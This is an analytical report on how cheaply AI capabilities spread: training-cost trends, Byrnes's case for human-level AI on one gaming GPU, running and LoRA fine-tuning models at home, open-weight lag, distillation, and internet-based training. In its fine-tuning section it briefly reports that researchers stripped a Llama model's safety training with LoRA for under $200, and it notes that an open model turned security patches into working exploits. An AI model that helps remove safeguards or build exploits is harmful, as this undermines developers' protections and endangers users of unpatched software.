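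Counting operations gives a partial check on Byrnes's guesses. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and a training set of about 10.7 billion tokens. OpenAI never published the number of passes over the data, but 10 to 20 is a reasonable range, so by the 6ND rule the run used between 9.6e20 and 1.9e21 FLOP. The $73 run used 4.33e19, according to nanochat's documentation, which is 22 to 44 times less. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, near the top of that range. The remaining 13- to 27-fold drop in cost must come from cheaper hardware and better use of it, for which Byrnes guessed a factor of 15.

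The FLOP needed fell 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold fall in cost. Even this rate may overstate the gain from newer methods, because GPT-2 was an inefficient starting point and nanochat was trained on educational text, which suits the tests.

The cost has kept falling. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists a run from March 2026 that took 2.02 hours and cost about $48. The latest reduction, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a different text collection. An RTX 4090 at 30% of its peak could do the $73 run's arithmetic in about 20 days, so one person can now train a model of GPT-2's level at home. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, though, and its history is little evidence of how fast the cost of a frontier model will fall.

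### From 1e26 to 1e24 FLOP

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time for it to fall from 1e26 to 1e24 FLOP is

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{26}/10^{24})}{\ln r} = \frac{4.6}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

The last column below does the same calculation for a fall to 7.9e20 FLOP, a year's work for one RTX 4090.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Years to 1e24 | Years to one RTX 4090 |
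|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 18 | 45 |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach; Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 9.8 | 25 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 6-fold | Ho and others, December 2025 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.1 | 2.9 |

All of these times assume that the rate stays constant and that a rate measured on one set of models applies to runs between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP. They also assume that two models with the same benchmark scores are equally capable, although developers can train a small model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it as useful in other work. Others will match the 1e26 run sooner than the table suggests if that run was wasteful, or later if it was already efficient.

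The catch-up rates also require that somebody has already trained the 1e26 model and that later developers can learn from it. For a developer with access to its outputs, a wait of two or three years seems plausible. A developer training from scratch on ordinary text should probably expect four years or more, since the faster estimates may include gains from distillation. The 60-fold rate is the riskiest to extrapolate because it is based on only about two years of models.

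The last column is much more speculative, because nobody knows whether a network small enough to train on the card in a year could hold everything a model trained with 1e26 FLOP has learned. Small models have also improved more slowly than the headline rates, so the later part of the fall could take longer than the earlier part.

At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, a 1e26 run costs about $98 million and a 1e24 run about $1 million. If the number of operations chips provide per dollar also keeps doubling every two and a half years, the smaller run would cost roughly $300,000 by the end of the 4.2-year wait. A university department or a small company could then afford it, if it already knew which methods and data to use. None of these figures includes the cost of the experiments needed to find that out.

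## Could a different learning algorithm reach human level on one consumer GPU?

Those forecasts all assume that developers will keep improving language models. Steven Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that such a system could learn from scratch on about one gaming GPU. If he is right, the yearly fall in the cost of language models is a poor guide to who could build human-level AI.

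### From the human cortex to a gaming card

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as the source of human intelligence. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that begins with random settings and has about 100 million repeating units. People have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the African savannah needed, so at least one general learning algorithm exists.

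Byrnes concludes that the brain's algorithm is fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. But a simple algorithm can still be hard to find. In a reply to the post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to work it out.

Byrnes also assumes that language models don't have this algorithm. People can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help from a smarter species, while no AI he knew of could do so without human help. He expects language models never will, but says he won't argue for this. His one example of the difference is that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained on text without grammar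 would not start producing grammar. The example shows that imitation isn't the only way to learn, which AlphaZero had already shown for board games.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes treats the amount of computing the brain does as an upper bound on what a program needs. He starts with about 1e14 connections between neurons, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. He counts one operation per signal, the low end of the 1 to 100 range in a report by Joe Carlsmith. The total is at most 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate and close to the RTX 4090's peak of 8.3e13.

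He thinks the real requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm without imitating its neurons. He doesn't justify the factor of 100, but he offers the analogy of emulating an old game console in software. The Super Nintendo, from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rough emulators ran well on 25-megahertz PCs. Even the rough ones needed about eight times the console's clock speed, so the example shows that exact simulation is wasteful but doesn't show that a program can need less computing power than the machine it copies.

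Memory may be a tighter limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised that to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized some 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs.

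Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run a human-level system at human speed, and an 85% chance that a top gaming PC from 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed. He assumes in both cases that people already know how to build such a system and have spent a few years making it efficient. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. If he is wrong by a factor of 1,000, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

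Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is far lower. He thinks a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do it on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes, who quotes these remarks, knows of no written justification for them. He particularly doubts the 286 claim, because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory and seems too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of live video.

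In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was far more than one GPU, at 3e17 FLOP/s, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s at peak. That forecast was for AI meeting an easier standard than von Neumann's.

### How long would training take?

The brain comparison estimates the computing needed to run a finished system. To extend the estimate to training, Byrnes notes that an engineer's brain does about 20 times as much computing in its first 20 years as in one year of work. Karnofsky's figure for the same ratio in AI systems was several hundred million. If the human ratio holds, a card that can run the system at human speed can also train it in 20 years.

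Byrnes expects developers to make training at least 100 times faster than a person grows up, partly by running many streams of experience in parallel. He thinks training might take many months on one card, and that researchers would more likely use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. He also says training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, or 2e22 FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison.

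These figures are slightly inconsistent. The table gives the training time for several compute totals. The H100 times are based on the average speed of the $73 nanochat run, about 5e14 FLOP/s per chip.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | One RTX 4090 at peak | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3e20 | 20 years at 1e12 FLOP/s | 3 months | 1.5 days |
| 1e22 | slightly less than a compute-optimal 10-billion-parameter model | 3.8 years | 3 weeks |
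| 2e22 | a thousandth of GPT-4 | 7.6 years | 7 weeks |
| 6.3e22 | 20 years at 1e14 FLOP/s | 24 years | 5 months |
| 1e24 | lifetime anchor | 380 years | 6.4 years |

One card could finish in months only with the lowest total, which depends on the 100-fold saving that Byrnes doesn't justify. Even that run would take nearly ten months if the card averaged 30% of its peak speed. The claim would be much less demanding if it allowed ten H100s, which would cost about $22,000 for seven weeks at the hourly price Q Labs gives.

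The single-card version also requires everything the system learns to fit in the card's memory, or to be stored so that the card can fetch it quickly. The system has to get its experience faster than a child does, which is easy with text and simulated worlds but hard with conversations with people or laboratory experiments. Whatever evolution built into the brain also has to be simple enough for programmers to write down. Byrnes thinks a small team could do this by trial and error. If the team had to repeat much of evolution's search, the lifetime figures would be far too low.

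### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Companies that spend billions on AI have not found such a powerful algorithm, which may be a reason to doubt that it exists. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is so much money to be made. But he points out that suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize. His examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for years, but they are not evidence that this algorithm exists.

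Cost may be part of the reason. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3e23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime by their count, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Few researchers could have afforded many runs of that size before 2025. However, cost explains less if the algorithm needs less computing. OpenAI used around 1e21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, more than the lowest total in the table.

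Finding the algorithm may also take much more computing than using it. If a researcher needed a thousand full training runs of 6.3e20 FLOP each to get the details right, one card would take 240 years, while a company could buy the same computing for about $600,000 at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers playing with small "toy" models, which would give early results with little computing and no full runs.

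The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that. The transformer's full advantage over the older LSTM design appeared only at scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes himself suggests that the field was slow to correct how it split compute between parameters and training tokens, partly because the mistake mattered little in small runs and was expensive to find. An algorithm better than the transformer could also look unremarkable in a small test.

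Some people doubt that there are much better learning algorithms left to find. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", and added that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) argues that teenagers learn to drive quickly because of their earlier life experience. If so, the speed of human learning is weaker evidence that AI lacks a better algorithm.

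### Would language models get there first?

In June 2025, Byrnes wrote that language models won't reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever training or tools developers add. He also doubted that they would discover the new algorithm on their own, and classed them with search engines and programming libraries as useful aids to human researchers. METR's 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview makes the comparison with search engines harder to defend, but the results of Epoch AI's employee test fit his view.

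Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that language models will fall short. It then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years has a chance of ending within the next t years of

$$P = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

Transformers, the last big idea, are nine years old. Based on that age alone, a very rough estimate is that an equally important new idea has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

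The essay's other argument matters more for who builds the first system. The large AI companies already own data centers, so they could give a promising new method enormous amounts of computing power as soon as they decided to pursue it. One of them might therefore build the first human-level system even if a gaming card would in principle be enough.

### Sudden or gradual progress

Greenblatt thinks developers will build worse versions of a new algorithm before the efficient one. The first useful version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts. Under the lifetime anchor, that is 1e27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, so only the largest companies could afford it. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could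 also combine an early version with language models, which would make progress even more gradual.

He uses the game of Go to estimate roughly how long AI might take to go from human level to strongly superhuman. Based on the training records of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that going from a skilled human player's level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more computing.

Byrnes replies that such an algorithm would do nothing impressive until it was nearly complete. After that point, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, over at most about two years. He argues that developers who understood the main idea could look up the rest in the roughly 100,000 detailed papers neuroscientists have published on the brain. He also thinks that mixing in imitation of human text would hold the system back, because a person who hears something puzzling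 asks about it instead of simply repeating it.

Another commenter objected that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, and developers should see partial successes too. Someone else replied that inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place.

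In his 2026 post, Byrnes argues that language models support his view, because he finds only modest gains from better learning algorithms, which suggests that developers quickly get close to the best version of a method. He adds that cheap training runs would let them test ideas much faster. He doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence, and the transformer fits his argument poorly, since its developers needed years of scaling to get impressive results.

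Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. This is compatible with Byrnes's 75%, because a gaming card could be enough to run a human-level system after years of refinement, even if the first such system fills a data center.

### What small networks have done

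The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, is often cited as a sign that much smaller systems can reason. It has only 7 million parameters. She tested it on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees two or three examples of a colored grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists *Less is More* as the winner of its top paper award.

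The model stores a current answer and a set of working notes as numbers. One small network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 steps. During training, the program corrects the answer at every step. The same method solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 such puzzles.

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training the model took more than 48 hours on four H100s, even though it has few parameters and can solve only one kind of puzzle. The training used about eight times as many H100 hours as the nanochat run that beat GPT-2.

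Later tests also make the result look less like general reasoning. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public version of the model on 400 puzzles. The model scored 40% when it attempted 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote, but 29.25% with a single attempt. Most of its accuracy came from the first round of recursion, which alone gave 38.25%. The model also receives an identifying code for each puzzle, and replacing these codes with blank or random ones reduced the score to zero. It is therefore unclear how the model could attempt a new puzzle without first learning a code for it, whereas a person can work from the examples alone.

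The ARC Prize Foundation had earlier found something similar when it analyzed the model's predecessor, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Correcting the answer over several steps raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, while its brain-inspired design added only about 3 percentage points over an ordinary network.

Large models have improved a lot since that comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. The tiny model shows that a well-chosen design can replace a huge number of parameters on a narrow task. For Byrnes's claim to hold, the same design would also have to handle language, science and everything else. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) takes a step in that direction by adapting the method to predict the next token.

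Work on learning from less data, such as Q Labs' contest, has so far tended to use more computing. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's site, proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered collections, with unusually large adjustments at each training step. It argues that this could save computing as well as data. Even if it did, a network with as many parameters as the brain has connections would not fit in a consumer GPU's memory.

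### Who could build it, and what would count as evidence

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once the algorithm was public, and rules aimed at large data centers would miss most of them. The same would be true if training took more than one card, because even a run at the lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP would cost about $1 million, which many companies and universities could pay. But if a company found the algorithm first and kept it secret, it might be the only one able to train such a system for a while.

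Training from scratch might not be necessary. Byrnes expects the parameters of any trained system to leak sooner or later, and adapting a trained system takes far less computing than training one. By his count, Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, mostly to individuals.

The best evidence for his view would be a system that starts from random settings, uses less than about 1e22 FLOP, and learns many unfamiliar games or tools with no more practice than a person needs. It should do this without separate code for each task. His view would also gain support if language models stalled for a long time despite much larger training runs.

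A language model that founded a company and ran it for years without human help would remove his main reason for thinking that an algorithm is missing. If it kept taking large clusters to show that new learning methods work, that would count against the idea that small teams can find the algorithm. A discovery that each connection in the brain does thousands of operations per signal would undermine the hardware estimate.

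The failure of today's small systems is much weaker evidence against him. In 2025 he guessed that the new algorithm was probably 5 to 25 years away, and he expects it to look unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence. Until then, he expects the same unimpressive toy models as someone who thinks no such algorithm exists.

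## What can hobbyists and small teams run, adapt and train?

Nobody has yet found an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, so people with little hardware mostly build on models that large companies have trained. Anyone with a gaming graphics card can run a fairly capable model, and can change its behavior on the same card in about a night. Training a model of similar quality from scratch can cost millions of dollars.

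### Running a model on one gaming card

Memory is the main limit on what a card can run. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the largest models that fit on a gaming card at roughly 4 bits per parameter, or 0.54 bytes with some overhead. The card must also hold a record of the text the model is working on, which takes about 7.1 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, and about 2.1 gigabytes of supporting software. For an RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes, this leaves room for

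$$\frac{24-7.1-2.1}{0.54} \approx 27\ \text{billion parameters}$$

The newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion parameters. Long answers lower both limits. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, and the record then takes up about 16 gigabytes. That cuts the limit to 11 billion parameters on the older card and 25 billion on the newer one, though there are ways to shrink the record.

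Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models that fit these limits with the best models of any kind. On average, the small models reached a given score 6 to 12 months later.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | combined score that includes the next two tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
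| LM Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since the lag is longest where people judge the answers. But the small models were gaining about 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

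Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its research up to late October 2026, contains no newer edition of this study, but scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, should fit on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released 12 months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released 10 months earlier. This suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, at the long end of the earlier range, but it is based on one model's score, which has an error margin of several points. The score is also for the version Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy at home may do slightly worse.

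### Open-weight models of any size

The best open-weight models are far too big for a gaming card. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 4-bit precision they take up about 360 gigabytes, which is more than the combined memory of eleven RTX 5090s. A small team can still rent machines that run such a model, or pay a company that hosts it.

Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

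Other measurements of the gap range from about three to eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

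The longer figures are probably more accurate for practical work, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. Closed companies also sometimes hold back their best models, so comparisons omit them. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller.

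A model can be months behind the best models and still be very capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

### Changing a model with low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Adjusting every parameter takes far more memory than running the model, so hobbyists usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

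Each layer of a network multiplies a list of incoming numbers, x, by large grids of parameters. Suppose one grid, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction made of two thin grids:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together they have about 131,000 parameters, 1/128 as many as W. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then works as usual but adjusts only A and B. Afterward the owner can add the product BA to W, or share A and B as a small separate file.

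In ordinary training, each adjustable parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. Fine-tuning all of a 27-billion-parameter model would therefore take 432 gigabytes. With LoRA, the card can store the unchanged parameters at 4 bits, as Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in 2023. If the thin grids add 0.5% as many parameters as the model has, or 135 million, the total is

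$$27 \times 0.54 + 0.135 \times 16 \approx 16.7\ \text{gigabytes}$$

An RTX 4090 then has about 7 gigabytes left for intermediate results, enough for fairly short passages.

The computing is also manageable. The backward pass no longer has to calculate corrections for W, so each token takes about 4N operations instead of 6N. Training on ten million tokens, roughly the text of 75 long novels, would take 1.1e18 operations, or about 12 hours on the card at 30% of its peak.

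This is enough to teach a model a style, a document format or a narrow task such as sorting a company's support messages. It can also undo the developer's safety training. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had done this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, using one GPU and less than $200.

LoRA is much less suited to teaching a model a large body of new knowledge. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with LoRA usually learned less programming and mathematics than fully fine-tuned models, especially from billions of tokens, but also forgot less of what they already knew. Fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities the model gained in its original training, so a hobbyist who starts with a weak model will probably end up with a weak model that is better at one thing.

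### What training from scratch costs

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The training used 3.3e24 FLOP, or 5.9e17 FLOP per dollar. Karpathy's $73 nanochat run had the same rate, though it was 76,000 times smaller. (Grok 4 cost about 40% less per operation.) The table applies this rate to runs of different sizes, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for the company models. The times assume that eight H100s work as fast as they did for nanochat.

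| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, GPT-2 level | 4.3e19 | $73 | 3 hours |
| What one RTX 4090 does in a year | 7.9e20 | $1,300 | 2.3 days |
| Compute-optimal model, 10 billion parameters | 1.23e22 | $21,000 | 5 weeks |
| phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft, 2024) | 3.7e22 | $63,000 | 3.5 months |
| Qwen-7B (Alibaba, 2023) | 1.0e23 | $170,000 | 9.5 months |
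| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, 2025) | 5.5e23 | $930,000 | 4.4 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3e24 | $5.6 million | 26 years |

Renting a machine to do a year of a gaming card's work costs about as much as buying the card, and the rented machine finishes in a weekend. People who train from scratch therefore have little reason to do it at home unless they already own the card. A hobbyist with savings might reach the third row of the table, and a funded startup or a university could reach the fifth or sixth. The last row is only a theoretical calculation, because training DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take over 10 terabytes of memory and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total.

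These prices cover one successful run by a team that already knows what to do. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes its earlier research and experiments. If the final run accounted for a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, all of that computing would cost $56 million. A team that copies a published method should need fewer experiments. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which can learn from others' work, still use much more computing for experiments than for final runs.

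Staff can cost more than the training run. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so 100 people at the middle of that range would cost $15 million a year. Somebody also has to collect and filter the training text, and may have to pay experts to write examples. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $61 million at roughly $30,000 each, not counting networking and buildings. Renting spreads the cost of the hardware over all its users, but a team would have to find somebody willing to rent out that many connected chips for two months.

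### How much small models owe to large ones

Some of the cheaper runs in the table also relied on other people's models. Microsoft, for instance, trained its Phi models partly on text that larger models had generated.

In 2025, DeepSeek tested distillation on models of various sizes by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The table lists the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond.

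| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion parameters active per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model fits easily on a gaming card. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training a model of this size on that many tokens once would take 3.4e20 FLOP, or about $570 at the rate above. But Alibaba had already used 1.6e24 FLOP to train the original model, which would cost about $2.7 million at the same rate, and DeepSeek had used 4e24 FLOP on R1. A hobbyist who repeated only the distillation would be doing about 1/16,000 of the total computation.

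The gains also depend heavily on the test. In one collection of scores, Alibaba's own chat version of the 32-billion-parameter model got 47% on GPQA Diamond, and the distilled version got 62%. On MMLU-Pro, they got 70% and 74%. Distillation may have taught the model to reason through problems while adding little knowledge. It reduced the training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on MATH.

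Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, thinks distillation, or training a model on a larger model's outputs, reduces the compute needed perhaps several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat comparable open models with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training method. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task requires recalling facts. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

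Companies can also limit which models hobbyists and small teams get. A frontier developer can restrict its best models to chosen customers, which would make it harder for others to train on their outputs, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude. Companies that publish their models' parameters may stop. Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed releases, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek-R1. The one-year lag between frontier models and those that run on a gaming card therefore depends partly on what a few companies choose to release, and it could grow quickly if they changed their minds.

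### Why cheaper training also helps the richest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of falling costs. They write a model's performance p as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a.

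The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. In 2021, $1,000 could pay for 200 of those training runs or one much larger run.

Suppose a small team has $10,000, a company has $500 million, and training costs fall tenfold. The team can now train what used to cost $100,000, and the company what used to cost $5 billion. The company still has 50,000 times the budget and will usually reach new capabilities first. Its lead may grow, because large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret. Gundlach and Fogelson's finding that the biggest improvements help more at larger scale also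 suggests that the lead may grow.

Small developers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra funding can barely improve them. Much of what people want from language models may be like this. Once a model that runs at home summarizes a contract well enough, its owner doesn't need the best model. But where models compete directly, as in trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

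Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to also appear first at the largest developers and spread later. The delay gives those developers time to warn others and build defenses. By the measurements above, the delay is currently between three months and a year for anyone who can use an open-weight model, as long as companies keep releasing them. It would be longer for anyone who had to train the model from scratch.

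### Could small teams invent better training methods?

A small team might also invent a better method, even if it couldn't afford to use it at full scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied how much computing such inventions had taken. He listed 36 innovations used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

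He concluded that about half of the 36 could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4e19 FLOP on eight GPUs from 2016. One RTX 4090 is about as fast as those eight GPUs together and could do the same arithmetic in less than three weeks.

The hardware result is less certain than "half of 36" sounds, because Barnett's table gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the innovations. Of those, 13 or 14 are within the limit, depending on whether a paper exactly at the limit counts. The other 13 are mostly newer and more expensive. Nine of them used at least 6.5e22 FLOP, which would take eight H100s more than six months. For example, DeepSeek's more compact way of storing earlier tokens took 1.56e23 FLOP, or about $260,000 of computing at the rate used above.

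The published experiments also leave out failed attempts, and often the later work that showed a method still helped in much larger models, so they understate how much computing was used. But they may overstate how much was needed, because researchers with less computing power would probably have run smaller experiments or let them run longer. Barnett covered only published methods and the first stage of training, so we can learn little from the study about how much computing it took to develop reasoning models.

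Small teams may find it harder to develop innovations in future. For innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold, so the cost nearly doubled each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 1e24 FLOP.

Some of that growth may only reflect researchers using whatever computing power they had. The transformer came from Google, which could have spent far more on it than it did, so a lack of computing power probably didn't keep others from inventing it first. Epoch AI notes that the best-funded companies also produced scaling laws and reasoning models, and that they employ many of the best researchers. A small team with a good idea can often afford to test it on a small model but may need a richer partner to test it on a large one.

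## How far can training over the internet go?

A team that can't pay for a large cluster could use decentralized training, which connects many people's computers over the internet. Together the machines may have plenty of computing power, but they have to keep exchanging updates, and home connections are slow.

In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each machine processes its own share of the text and calculates a correction for every parameter, which together form the gradient. The machines then average their gradients, so that all the copies change in the same way and stay identical.

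Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, at a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training text was 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so the number of steps is

$$\frac{14.8\times10^{12}}{63\times10^{6}} \approx 235{,}000$$

At every step, each machine has to send its gradient and receive the average, with 32 bits for each parameter:

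$$\frac{2 \times 671\times10^{9} \times 32\ \text{bits}}{60\times10^{6}\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 716{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 8.3\ \text{days}$$

All the steps together take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. The participants would have to reduce the communication about 20,000-fold to fit it into 100 days.

### Many local steps between synchronizations

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, in which each machine trains its own copy for many steps before it contacts the others. After H local steps, each of the M machines subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with, and the machines average the differences:

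$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

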